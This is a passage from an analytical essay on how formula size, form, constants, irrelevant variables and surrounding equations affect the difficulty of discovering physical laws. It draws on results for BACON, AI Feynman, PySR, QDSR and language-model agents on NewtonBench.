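People also find shorter rules easier to learn. In experiments published in 2000, Jacob Feldman tested people on Boolean concepts, which are categories defined by logical rules about yes-or-no features. Participants studied objects sorted into members and non-members, then classified objects themselves. Across 41 types of concept, difficulty rose in proportion to the length of the concept's shortest logical formula.

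Feldman's measure also depends on the choice of symbols. It counts how many times features appear in a formula built from "and", "or" and "not". The rule "an odd number of the three features is present" needs ten mentions, but only three if "exclusive or" is also allowed. The proportionality may therefore reflect which operations come naturally to people, as well as the formula's length.

In 1973, Rowell Huesmann and Chao-Ming Cheng proposed a theory of how people induce mathematical functions from numbers, a task closer to finding numerical laws than learning Boolean concepts is. In their theory, people search through an ordered set of hypotheses and try simple functions before complicated ones, so a function later in the order should take longer to find. This resembles Levin's search with a human prior.

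José Hernández-Orallo applied Levin's ideas more directly in the C-test, which asks people to continue sequences of letters. He rated each sequence's difficulty with a computable variant of Levin's complexity measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If a program's prior probability halves with each extra bit, this sum equals the logarithm of Solomonoff's t/p. The sequence a, d, g, j is rated 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x is rated 12 because it interleaves two simpler sequences. People did worse on sequences with higher ratings.

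The C-test comes closest of the three to the score that forecasters want, because its ratings come from theory rather than earlier results. But its sequences have no noise and only a few symbols, and everyone who takes it knows the alphabet. None of this shows that each extra operator in a physical law raises its difficulty for people by a fixed number of logits.

### Evidence from programs

There is enough evidence to estimate roughly how much harder each added operator makes a formula for programs to find. In *MOSAIC-SR*, Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared many programs on the 120 physics formulas that *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* had sorted into easy, medium and hard sets. Their own program, also called MOSAIC-SR, uses a neural network trained on synthetic formulas to generate sketches from the data, which are formulas with blanks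 for the variables and constants. The program then fills in the blanks and improves the results through 24 parallel searches, each of which tries 300 small changes.

The table shows the percentage of formulas that four of the programs recovered. The MOSAIC-SR team divided its runs into groups, and the operator counts come from the sizes of those groups. The last column is the fall in log-odds from easy to hard.

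| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Fall in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median operators in the true formula | 3 | 5 or 6 | 9 to 11 | |
| MOSAIC-SR | 84.7% | 55.0% | 34.8% | 2.3 |
| PySR | 60.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 3.6 |
| GP-GOMEA | 24.7% | 19.5% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| FFX | 14.0% | 17.5% | 11.6% | 0.2 |

A typical hard formula has six to eight more operators than an easy one. The difference in difficulty averages 0.3 to 0.4 logits per operator for MOSAIC-SR and 0.4 to 0.6 for PySR, around a tenth of the four expected from an unguided search. FFX, a form of sparse regression, did slightly better on the medium set than on the easy one, so formula size seems to have little effect on its performance.

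The programs may lose so little per operator because they can keep a partly correct formula and improve it, while a blind search has to find the whole formula at once. MOSAIC-SR also benefits from a learned prior. But part of the difference comes from averaging over formulas of unequal difficulty. If half the formulas in a set were trivial and the other half impossible, a tenfold increase in effort would not change the success rate. The team's tests on the easy set show a similar effect. Increasing the number of parallel searches from 1 to 48, with 500 steps each, raised recovery from 56.7% to 87.8%. Recovery therefore rose by 1.7 logits while the natural logarithm of the effort rose by 3.9.

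These estimates are rough because the sets differ in the range of their data as well as in size, and longer formulas tend to have more variables. The PySR figures come from the study that introduced the sets, so the conditions may have differed. Testing formulas that differ only in length, with several attempts at each, would give a cleaner estimate.

The MOSAIC-SR team also looked at size within each set by tracking how quickly the program's error fell, which measures how well the program fit the data, not whether it recovered the formula. The team divided the medium set's 200 runs, five for each of 40 formulas, into those on formulas with fewer than five operators, with five or six, and with more than six. The runs on the shortest formulas reached a low error sooner, but the medians of the three groups were not strictly in order of size. The team attributes the remaining variation to the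 algebraic structure of each formula, and formulas of equal size can differ greatly in difficulty. In the hard set, the medians for the two groups of shorter formulas crossed the accuracy threshold, an R² of 0.999, early, but the median for formulas with more than 11 operators had not reached it after 100 seconds.

The number of operators in the network's top sketch separated fast runs from slow ones better than the number in the true formula. In the medium set, runs whose sketch had fewer than 13 operators typically crossed the threshold in about 10 seconds, and those with 13 to 17 operators in about 30. When the sketch had more than 17, the median run had not crossed it within the 50 seconds shown. The sketches were often much too long. In the easy set, where no true formula has more than four operators, about a third of the runs began with a sketch that had more than 15.

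Sketch length can't serve as a difficulty score, because testers learn it only after the solver has looked at the data. But it fits Solomonoff's view that difficulty depends on how far the solver has to go from what it already expects. Sketch length may be a successful predictor because a long sketch slows the search by giving it more to repair. Or a long sketch may be only a sign that the network did not recognise the formula, in which case a shorter one would be no better. The team suggests drawing a new sketch whenever the first is unusually long. Trying this on the same formulas would help to tell the two explanations apart, since it should speed up the search only if the length itself is the obstacle.

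## The form of the formula

A longer formula can be easier to find than a shorter one. The *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a well-known university textbook, contains this formula from the theory of magnetism:

μH/(kT) + μαM/(εc²kT)

It has eight operators even in its shortest form. The textbook's formula for the mass of a body moving at speed v needs only five:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

In *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints*, Bruneton (2025) ran PySR five times on noiseless data from each formula. PySR recovered the longer formula in all five runs and the shorter one in only one. The longer formula contains only sums, products and ratios, and programs have been finding laws of that kind since the 1970s.

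### BACON's rules

BACON's rules take the ratio of two columns of numbers that rise together and the product of two that move in opposite directions. Schaffer (1993), in *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, applies these rules to modern figures for five planets that Kepler knew, with distances in millions of miles and periods in days:

| | Distance d | Period p | d/p | d²/p | d³/p² |
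|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 36.00 | 88.0 | 0.409 | 14.7 | 6.025 |
| Venus | 67.25 | 224.7 | 0.299 | 20.1 | 6.024 |
| Earth | 93.00 | 365.3 | 0.255 | 23.7 | 6.028 |
| Mars | 141.75 | 687.0 | 0.206 | 29.2 | 6.035 |
| Jupiter | 483.80 | 4,332.1 | 0.112 | 54.0 | 6.034 |

The period p rises with the distance d, so BACON forms the ratio d/p. This ratio falls as d rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets d²/p. This product rises as d/p falls, so BACON multiplies d²/p by d/p and gets d³/p². All five values of d³/p² lie within 0.1% of their average, and BACON proposes that this quantity is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

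Rules like these can find any law in which whole-number powers of two quantities multiply to a constant. BACON also checks whether one column is a linear function of another. In Georg Ohm's electrical measurements, the product xy falls in a roughly straight line as x rises, which is equivalent to x = k₂/(y − k₁).

With more variables, BACON holds all but one of them fixed and treats the slopes and intercepts of its lines as new columns. Langley and Zytkow show how this leads to Joseph Black's law for the temperature of a mixture:

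T = (M₁T₁ + M₂T₂) / (M₁ + M₂)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the masses of two quantities of the same liquid, and T₁ and T₂ are their starting temperatures. When only T₂ varies, T is linear in T₂ with slope M₂/(M₁ + M₂). The slope rises with M₂, so BACON divides M₂ by the slope and gets M₁ + M₂, which is linear in M₂. BACON therefore finds a five-operator formula in steps that each involve only two columns.

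These rules cannot produce exponentials or sines. If y = eˣ and x runs from 1 to 5, y/x rises with x, so BACON forms y/x². That column falls until x = 2 and then rises, so neither rule applies to it. Dividing by further powers of x would not help, because no power of x grows like an exponential. BACON did rediscover the law of refraction, in which the sines of two angles have a constant ratio, but its developers told it to examine the sines, as Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. A later version received the lengths of the sides of a triangle, which he thinks gave away the answer in the same way.

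Donald Gerwin's earlier program had the opposite strengths. Its list of functions included sines, cosines and logarithms, and it searched for terms that are added together, so a function such as x² sin x + ln x suited it. According to Langley and Zytkow, it found many of the 15 noisy functions in Gerwin's experiments. The difficulty of finding a sine therefore depends on whether the solver has sines on its list and can isolate the term that contains one.

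People seem to use rules similar to BACON's. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people data equivalent to Kepler's without saying what the numbers measured. Four found the law and a fifth came very close. Recordings showed that the participants mainly searched through possible functions, using heuristics like those in BACON. Treated as one solver, the group was about 0.9 logits below even odds of finding the law. With so few people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%.

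### Breaking a problem into parts

A solver can also look for properties of the unknown formula that allow it to split the problem. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, list six such properties, which are common in physics for reasons that remain controversial. Their program, also called AI Feynman, uses each of them:

| Property | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Units | Combines variables into ratios without units, which usually leaves fewer variables |
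| Symmetry | Adds the same amount to two variables and, if the output stays the same, replaces both with their difference |
| Separability | Checks whether the formula is a product or sum of two parts with no variables in common, then solves each part alone |
| Low-order polynomial | Solves a set of linear equations for the coefficients, up to the fourth power |
| Composition | Tries strings of symbols in order of length, which works if a few simple functions make up the formula |
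| Smoothness | Trains a neural network to estimate the output between the data points |

The tests for symmetry and separability depend on the neural network. To see whether f(x₁, x₂) is a product of two parts, for example, the program picks constants c₁ and c₂ and checks whether

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) × f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

The data rarely contain exactly these points, so the program takes the values from the network. It tests for sums, products and ratios of two variables in the same way as for differences.

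Newton's law of gravitation becomes much harder if the data give the coordinates of both bodies instead of the distance between them:

F = G m₁ m₂ / ((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²)

This version has nine variables. AI Feynman first uses the units to reduce them to six ratios, such as m₂/m₁ and x₂/x₁. It then finds two symmetries, because the force depends only on the difference between the y coordinates and the difference between the z coordinates. This leaves four variables. Next it finds that the mass ratio separates from the rest. The mass part is a simple polynomial, and the other part becomes a polynomial when the program inverts it.

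Splitting a formula into parts greatly reduces the number of trees a solver must search. With four kinds of operator and four leaf symbols, a solver can build 8.9 billion trees that contain six operators. If the formula separates at one operator into parts with two and three operators, the solver searches only 84,000 trees, about 100,000 times fewer.

Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from the Feynman lectures and compared it with Eureqa, a commercial genetic programming system. Each program had up to two hours of computing time per equation. AI Feynman solved all 100 and Eureqa solved 71, although the paper's conclusion gives 68. Without information about units, AI Feynman still solved 93. These scores overstate its ability, because its developers had tuned it on the same 100 equations. After fixing the settings, they chose 20 harder equations from other physics books.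 AI Feynman solved 90% of these and Eureqa solved 15%.

A third set of formulas gives better evidence about the role of form. Most of them were arbitrary combinations of functions, without the symmetries and separable parts of real physics. AI Feynman solved 66.7% of them and Eureqa 48.9%. This set was harder than the 20 physics equations for AI Feynman but much easier for Eureqa, so no single difficulty score could predict both results.

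AI Feynman missed two physics equations, and these failures also had as much to do with the program as with the equations. One equation gives the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves. It is separable, but it contains a fifth power, which made the output vary so widely that the neural network missed the separation. The program would then have needed about two years to find the formula by trying strings of symbols. The other equation gives the force on an electric charge near a sphere at a fixed voltage, and the same kind of search would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe. Much of that time was due to a factor of 4π, which took seven symbols to write. Udrescu and Tegmark note that the factor would have disappeared in different units, and that the search would have been quick if the program had also had a symbol for squaring.

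### What makes a form hard

Genetic programs like Eureqa and PySR improve a formula gradually, so they need partly correct formulas to fit better than wrong ones. Sums usually meet this condition, because each correct term removes some of the error. In a ratio, the numerator alone may fit worse than a straight line, and the program then discards it. Udrescu and Tegmark add that the search can get stuck on a fairly accurate formula of the wrong form, because every small change makes the fit worse.

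Constants inside a function create a similar trap. If the law is a sin(5x) and only a is unknown, the squared error is a parabola in a, with one lowest point that is easy to find. Now suppose the law is sin(5x), the data cover x from 0 to 10, and the solver has the right form, sin(ωx), but not the value of ω. The average squared error is roughly

1 − sin(10(ω − 5)) / (10(ω − 5))

This curve has a deep valley at ω = 5, less than one unit wide, with shallow ripples on both sides. A fitting routine that always moves downhill reaches the valley only if it starts within about 0.45 of the right value. Otherwise it stops in a ripple, and the solver may reject the correct form because it appears to fit badly. Doubling the range of x makes the valley half as wide. An error surface with many such dips is called rugged.

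A constant inside an exponential causes less trouble of this kind, but its value has to be very precise. If kx reaches 20, raising k by 1% raises exp(kx) by 22%.

Constants can change the difficulty even when the target formula has an easy form. In 2001, Jason Daida and colleagues studied a test problem called binomial-3, in which the target is always (1 + x)³ and only the range from which the genetic program draws its random constants changes. A wider range makes the problem harder, partly because the program is less likely to draw a constant near 1, which the formula needs. A constant drawn evenly from −1 to 1 has a 5% chance of landing within 0.1 of 1, while a constant drawn from −1,000 to 1,000 has a 0.01% chance. These odds don't fully explain the difficulty, because the program can also make a 1 by dividing x by itself. Since the law and the data stay the same, the added difficulty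 comes entirely from the solver's settings.

Nesting one function inside another makes the inner one harder to find, because the solver has only the outer function's output to work from. In simple cases, AI Feynman avoids this problem by transforming the output first. For example, squaring a distance removes the square root and leaves a polynomial. But nesting can also provide a shortcut. Bruneton's program, QDSR, can write the square root in the relativistic mass formula as sin(arccos(v/c)), and it recovered the mass formula in all ten runs.

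Differences between nearly equal terms are awkward because a small error in either term can dominate the result. Consider the distance between two points, each described by an angle and a distance from the origin:

√(x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂))

If both points are 5 units from the origin and their angles differ by 0.1 radians, the squares add up to 50 and the cosine term subtracts 49.75, leaving 0.25. An error of half a per cent in the cosine term would be almost as large as this remainder. A formula that is nearly right can therefore fit very badly for points that are close together.

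A formula's form can also be hard to discover because a wrong formula fits the data almost perfectly. Max Planck's law of radiation contains the expression 1/(exp(x) − 1), where x is proportional to frequency divided by temperature. Bruneton reports that both PySR and QDSR tend to settle on very accurate approximations, such as long polynomials, for this and similar targets. QDSR stops when R² is within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1, and some wrong formulas meet even that criterion.

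Bruneton reports results for 117 equations, nearly all of those in AI Feynman's two physics sets. QDSR is a genetic program that sorts formulas into a grid by length and by the number of constants, variables and functions, and keeps the best one in each cell. This prevents a single good approximation from crowding out short or unusual formulas. On average, QDSR recovered 91.6% of the equations and PySR recovered 65.8%. On the 14 equations that Bruneton classes as difficult, PySR never succeeded, while QDSR's success rate averaged 31% and ranged from 0% to 70%.

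The first two rows of the table show equations that were easy for QDSR, and the other rows show some of these difficult equations. The last column shows whether AI Feynman had solved each equation in 2020.

| Equation | PySR | QDSR | AI Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitation, with coordinates | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Power of gravitational waves | 0% | 100% | No |
| Waves in a metal pipe, √(ω²/c² − π²/d²) | 0% | 70% | Yes |
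| Force on a charge near a sphere | 0% | 50% | No |
| Planck's law of radiation | 0% | 40% | Yes |
| Distance from two angles, with a cosine | 0% | 10% | Yes |
| Change in a light ray's angle for a moving observer | 0% | 0% | Yes |

The comparison with PySR is uneven. PySR had five runs of 30 minutes and could not nest functions, which may have ruled out a cosine under a square root. QDSR had ten runs of up to six hours, though PySR tested more formulas because it is so fast. Five runs are also too few to measure the difficulty of a single equation. The formulas for the charge density and the mass of a moving body are the same except for their letters, yet a version of QDSR without units recovered the charge density formula in 80% of runs and the mass formula in 40%.

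Still, the equations that are hard for one program are often easy for another. Bruneton describes five of the 14 as apparently "inherently difficult", but AI Feynman had solved all five. It solved Planck's law in 22 seconds, because dimensional analysis reduces the law to a short formula in one variable, and a program that tries every short expression can't get stuck on an approximation. But Bruneton also quotes a recovery rate of about 53% for its successor, AI Feynman 2.0, from another group's tests, so AI Feynman is not simply the better program.

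Whether QDSR finds the coordinate version of the gravitation formula depends on the list of symbols it is given. It never found the formula with only the original variables, even with the help of units. Bruneton then added ready-made combinations to the list, including every possible squared distance between pairs of coordinates. This gave the program 50 extra symbols to choose from, but it shortened the formula to Gm₁m₂/n, where n is one of the new symbols, and QDSR found it in every run.

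### Laws in real measurements

The Feynman equations come with noiseless, computer-generated data, and developers also made early tests on historical laws easier. Heeffer points out that BACON first rediscovered Kepler's third law from data on three planets that its developers had made up to obey the law exactly. According to Schaffer, when they used real data, they set the program's error tolerance separately for each law, just high enough for BACON to find it. EmpiricalBench, a test set that Miles Cranmer published with PySR, consists of nine historical laws, including Kepler's and Planck's. Such famous laws may differ from the relations that scientists propose in their everyday work.

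Schaffer avoided this problem by sampling. He went through early issues of the *Physical Review*, a leading American physics journal, and collected every table of data for which the scientist had proposed a relation between two variables. He finalized all his programs and settings before collecting the 100 cases for the main test. He counted an answer as correct if it had the same form as the scientist's, even if the constants differed.

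A version of BACON with a tolerance of 30% agreed with the scientist in 33 cases and proposed a different relation in 31. A tolerance of 7.5% reduced these figures to 18 and 14. When BACON proposed a more complex relation, like the one in Ohm's data, it was usually wrong, with about three matches and nine mismatches at the 30% tolerance. Schaffer thinks it unlikely that any of the mismatches were real patterns the scientists had overlooked, since the scientists knew far more about the subject.

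Searching for the right form was rarely the obstacle. Four simple forms accounted for 70% of the relations that scientists proposed:

| Form | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Proportional, y = kx | 14 |
| Straight line, y = k₁x + k₂ | 21 |
| Power law, y = k₁x^k₂ | 16 |
| Power law plus a constant | 19 |
| Other | 30 |

A program that checked only six simple power relations, with no search, did slightly better than a restricted version of BACON. Schaffer's best program also considered very few forms but judged them more carefully. For power relations, it compared the best candidate with the runner-up and accepted it more readily if the runner-up left much more of the variation unexplained. For straight lines, it checked whether the remaining errors formed a curve. The program agreed with the scientist in 31.5 cases and disagreed in 10.

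These results suggest that tests based on the Feynman equations exaggerate the importance of search and may also exaggerate the value of units. Schaffer found that a program that required consistent units would almost always have ruled out the scientist's own relation, often because the laboratory used arbitrary measures. Ohm, for instance, used metal strips as resistors and recorded their resistance in inches.

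Real tables can even favour the wrong form. Around the year 160, Ptolemy published the angles at which light bends as it passes from air into water. Heeffer found that a quadratic formula matches all eight entries exactly:

r = (33i − i²) / 4

Here r is the angle of refraction in degrees and i is the angle of incidence in tens of degrees. The true law, which uses sines, gives about 48° for the last entry, where Ptolemy has 50°. According to Heeffer, Ptolemy adjusted his measurements to fit a pattern from Babylonian astronomy, in which each step is smaller than the last by a fixed amount. A solver that fitted this table perfectly would have found that pattern instead of the law of refraction.

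### Features for a difficulty score

The best candidate for a general measure of how hard a formula's form makes it to discover is how well simpler, wrong formulas fit the same data. Every solver that judges formulas by fit faces this problem, whether it is a genetic program approximating Planck's law or a program choosing between a line and a curve for data from the *Physical Review*. Testers can measure this in advance by fitting a standard list of simple forms, such as Schaffer's four, and recording how much variation the best one leaves unexplained. They need to use the actual data, because the fit depends on the range of values covered. For example, m₀(1 + v²/(2c²)) matches the relativistic mass to within 0.004% for speeds below a tenth of the speed of light, but is far too low near the speed of light.

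The number of unknown constants inside sines, exponentials and other functions is also worth including. It should affect difficulty for any solver that fits constants numerically, including a language-model agent that writes code to do so. AI Feynman mostly avoids the problem on its test equations because their constants are simple numbers that it can write in symbols.

Symmetry and separability should count in the difficulty scale only for solvers that use them, because the set of formulas that is harder for AI Feynman is not the one that is harder for Eureqa. An agent that can run experiments might also benefit from these properties, since it can hold some variables fixed and study the others, but this needs testing. If testers measure a formula's size in the solver's own symbols, the scale doesn't need a separate entry for a sine or a square root. The range of random constants and the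 stopping rule belong in the description of the solver.

None of these comparisons gives a reliable estimate, in logits, of any feature's effect on difficulty, because the equations differ in too many ways. A cleaner experiment would use pairs of formulas with the same operators, variables and range of data, such as a·sin(x) and sin(a·x), and run each solver many times on both.

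## More variables, irrelevant variables and surrounding equations

People often call a discovery problem "high-dimensional" when it involves many quantities, which can happen in three ways. The law itself may contain many variables, as Newton's law of gravitation does when it is written with the six coordinates of the two bodies instead of the distance between them. The data may include irrelevant variables, such as the bodies' temperatures. Or the solver may need other, known equations to get from the measurements to the law. For example, an agent that times echoes has to convert its timings into speeds before it can study the speed of sound. How much each adds to the difficulty depends heavily on the solver, especially on whether it can run experiments.

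### Variables in the law

A solver that tries every combination of k values for each of d variables needs k^d measurements. With five values each, Newton's law takes 125 measurements if the variables are two masses and a distance, and 390,625 if they are two masses and six coordinates.

Varying one factor at a time from a fixed starting point takes only 1 + d(k − 1) measurements, or 13 for the version with a distance. This is enough if the law is a product of separate functions, one for each variable. As in AI Feynman's test for separability, the solver can then multiply the results of the three scans and divide twice by the force at the starting point, which gives the force for every combination of the values they cover. A power law needs even fewer measurements, because its logarithm is a sum:

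ln F = ln G + a ln m₁ + b ln m₂ + c ln r

This equation has four unknown numbers, so four well-chosen noiseless measurements (d + 1 in general) determine the law if the solver already knows it is a power law.

Scans can mislead when the variables don't separate. Suppose the force is (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5. With the other quantities at 1, varying the first mass gives (m₁ + 1)² and varying the second gives (m₂ + 1)². The formula (m₁ + 1)²(m₂ + 1)²/(4r^1.5) also fits both scans, and it differs from the true law only when neither mass is 1. At r = 1 with both masses equal to 3, the true law gives 36 and the other formula gives 64. A solver that thinks of this experiment needs only one more measurement. Otherwise, it can measure a grid of the two masses alone, which at five values per variable takes 25 measurements instead of the 125 for all three variables. The size of the largest group of variables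 that don't separate should therefore predict difficulty better than the total number of variables, at least for solvers that can experiment.

Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, built one-at-a-time scans into a procedure for language models. The procedure first varies each input separately, using at least d + 1 measurements, and fits a power law to the results. The model then proposes laws, and a program chooses further measurements. On NewtonBench laws of medium difficulty, the procedure reduced the measurements per task from 43.0 to 8.9 for GPT-4.1 with a code interpreter, and raised the share of laws it recovered from 37.5% to 43.1%. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery rate improved more, from 16.7% to 40.3%, while its measurements fell from 22.5 to 8.6. The scans may not explain all of the improvement, because the procedure also did the fitting for the model and allowed it only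 four measurements at a time after the first scan.

Across 576 trials, no version of either model recovered the altered laws for damped oscillation, polarised light or the Bose–Einstein distribution, which gives the average number of particles in a quantum state. This fits the argument about separation, because all three laws contain a sum or difference inside another function, and a power-law fit can't reveal that form.

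NewtonBench gives little evidence of how much difficulty each variable adds, because most of its laws have only two or three inputs. In PhysGym, another interactive physics benchmark, success falls as the number of variables rises. An extra variable in the law also makes the formula longer, so a difficulty score that includes both variables and operators must avoid counting the same difficulty twice.

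### Irrelevant variables

An irrelevant variable leaves the law unchanged but gives the solver more symbols to choose from. A program that draws four-operator trees at random needs about 46,000 draws on average to find Newton's law. Adding three irrelevant variables raises the average to about 483,000, because there are more possible trees but no more correct ones. This is an increase of 2.4 nats, or about 0.8 per variable.

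*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* tested the effect on real programs. It built a new dataset, SRSD, from the 120 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark had collected, mostly from the Feynman lectures. In the original data, nearly every quantity was a random number between 1 and 5, even the speed of light. This made some different laws identical as regression problems. For example, friction (F = μN) and the force on a charge (F = qE) were both the product of two numbers between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the problems had at least one such duplicate. SRSD gives physical constants their true values and takes the ranges of the variables from typical experiments, usually with a hundredfold spread.

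The range measure, which helps to sort the problems into easy, medium and hard sets, is |log₁₀(largest value − smallest value)|. Oddly, it depends on the units. A length that varies by one nanometre scores 9 in metres and 0 in nanometres, although the law and the experiment are the same.

A second version of each problem adds one to three irrelevant variables, about two on average, which the study calls dummy variables. Their scales are random and range from around 10⁻³² to 10³². Eight programs attempted both versions, with up to 24 hours per problem. The table shows how many formulas each program recovered, first without and then with the irrelevant variables.

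| Program | Easy (30) | Medium (40) | Hard (50) | All (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 18 → 6 | 12 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 32 → 8 |
| uDSR | 15 → 3 | 7 → 3 | 2 → 0 | 24 → 6 |
| DSR | 14 → 3 | 4 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 19 → 4 |
| AI Feynman 2.0 | 9 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 11 → 0 |
| AFP-FE | 7 → 5 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 5 |
| AFP | 6 → 5 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 5 |
| gplearn | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| E2E | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

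PySR's overall recovery rate fell from 27% to 7%, or 1.6 logits, about 0.8 per irrelevant variable. The figure for uDSR is almost the same. Both match the prediction for random search, but I suspect this is a coincidence, because PySR doesn't search at random and an extra operator lowers its recovery rate only about a tenth as much as a similar calculation predicts. The extreme scales may have caused some of the drop, particularly for programs that rely on neural networks, such as AI Feynman. AFP and AFP-FE, two genetic programs, lost only one or two of their easy formulas.

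A formula can predict accurately and still include irrelevant variables. When irrelevant variables were added to the easy problems, the share on which DSR reached an R² above 0.999 rose from 63% to 77%, but its recovery rate fell from 47% to 10%. About 45% of its accurate formulas contained at least one irrelevant variable. This can happen when the variable has almost no effect, since adding a quantity of around 10⁻³⁰ to a formula rarely changes the result. PySR used irrelevant variables in about two thirds of its formulas, but never in an accurate one, so users could have spotted those failures from the poor fit.

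An irrelevant variable should be a much smaller obstacle for a solver that can run experiments, because the solver can change that variable alone and check whether the output changes. A single test can still mislead. For example, changing the force on a lever has no effect on the torque, rF sin θ, if the angle θ is zero. Repeating the test from a second starting point usually solves this.

The evidence from language models is indirect. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) introduced 57 tasks about the rates of enzyme reactions. The agent controls seven inputs, including four concentrations, the temperature and the acidity, without being told which ones appear in the law. The paper's own system, which combines language models with PySR, recovered 35.1% of these laws and 67.6% of the NewtonBench laws that it could query directly. But Yu and colleagues found no consistent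 gap with simpler agents. Gemini-3.7-Flash recovered 88% of the enzyme laws and 57% of the isolated NewtonBench laws, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite recovered 64% and 68%, and Muse-Glimmer-30B 69% and 81%. The laws also differ in form and familiarity, so we can't isolate the effect of the irrelevant inputs from these figures, but such inputs are clearly not a serious obstacle for every agent. A difficulty score should therefore give irrelevant variables much more weight when the solver receives a fixed table than when it can experiment.

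### The design of NewtonBench

NewtonBench is the best source of evidence on surrounding equations, because it varies them separately from the law. Zheng and colleagues started with 12 known laws, including those for gravitation, electric force, refraction, radioactive decay and the speed of sound. Each has three easy, three medium and three hard altered versions, which gives 108 laws. For gravitation, the versions are as follows, each multiplied by a constant:

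| Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| m₁m₂/r^1.5 | (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 | (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 |
| m₁/r² | m₁/r^2.6 | m₁^1.3/r^2.6 |
| (m₁m₂)²/r² | (m₁m₂)²r² | (m₁² + m₂²)r² |

The second row illustrates Zheng and colleagues' warning that their levels mix complexity with unfamiliarity. Its hard law has nine nodes, as many as Newton's original, and is still a power law that four measurements could determine. The main change is in its exponents, which no longer match the textbook. In the first row, the medium and hard laws are the same size, but the hard one contains a sum, so the masses no longer separate. Even within gravitation, then, laws labelled "hard" are difficult for quite different reasons.

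Each of the 108 laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the isolated setting, the agent chooses the inputs and receives the law's output. In a simple system, it receives a quantity that depends on that output through other equations. For example, to study the speed of sound, the agent sends a pulse towards a wall at distance d and receives only the time t until the echo returns. Because the principle behind the relation t = 2d/v is known, the agent can calculate v = 2d/t and then study how v depends on the gas. Complex systems involve more calculation, with an average of 2.4 surrounding equations containing 8.2 operations in total, compared with 1.75 equations containing 5.2 operations in simple systems.

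Without noise, these equations don't remove any information about the hidden law. Zheng and colleagues prove that every task is solvable under the assumptions built into their design. These include that the agent can reverse the known equations along at least one path and can control the inputs to the hidden law. The agent can therefore convert each measurement into a direct measurement of the law's output, and the extra difficulty comes entirely from planning the experiments and doing the algebra. PySR can't do this conversion itself, so Zheng and colleagues tested it only on isolated laws. If a person did the conversion first, PySR would face the same problem in all three settings.

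### Results on NewtonBench

The agents had up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 measurements in each. The table gives the percentage of laws recovered from noiseless data. The first five rows show Zheng and colleagues' results for 2025 models without a code interpreter. The last three show results that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, from tests that used a simple agent loop.

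| Model | Isolated, easy | Isolated, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 93.1 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| o4-mini | 88.9 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |
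| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 86.1 | 44.4 | 38.0 | 3.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.7 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |

On easy isolated laws, GPT-5 was barely ahead of o4-mini. The gap grew with difficulty, and on hard laws in complex systems GPT-5 succeeded about fourteen times as often. A benchmark with only easy isolated laws would have made the two models look almost equal.

The two sources of difficulty also seem to reinforce each other. Between easy and hard laws, GPT-5's score fell by only 3 percentage points when the law was isolated but by 33 points in a complex system, and the difference remains when measured in logits. This is plausibly because an agent working through surrounding equations can get either the formula or the conversion wrong, and when its formula doesn't fit, it has to decide which is at fault. A difficulty score that adds a fixed amount for a complex system would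 miss this effect.

The 2026 models do not show clear progress, but none is among that year's strongest models. Muse-Glimmer-30B did slightly better than GPT-5 on easy laws in complex systems and much worse on hard ones. Yu and colleagues' procedure for tracking hypotheses raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's overall score to 72.1%, still a little below GPT-5. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different language models to judge whether a submitted formula was correct. Of the two newer Gemini models, Gemini-3.7-Flash was 9 points behind Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench as a whole, but slightly ahead in complex systems and 23 points ahead on the enzyme laws.

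The number of surrounding equations, or of operations in them, doesn't predict their effect very well. The complex system for gravitation has 22 operations and the one for heat transfer has 10, yet the models recovered 32% of the laws in the first and only 3.3% in the second. Zheng and colleagues give two different overall averages for heat transfer, 37.0% and 26.3%, so the 3.3% may not be exact, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain. A better measure might be how many steps the agent needs to reverse the equations, and whether the quantities it controls also appear in them. In the echo experiment, for example, the distance to the wall affects only the conversion, so the agent can hold it constant. When an input affects both the law and the conversion, the agent has to separate the two effects.

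### When a code interpreter hurts

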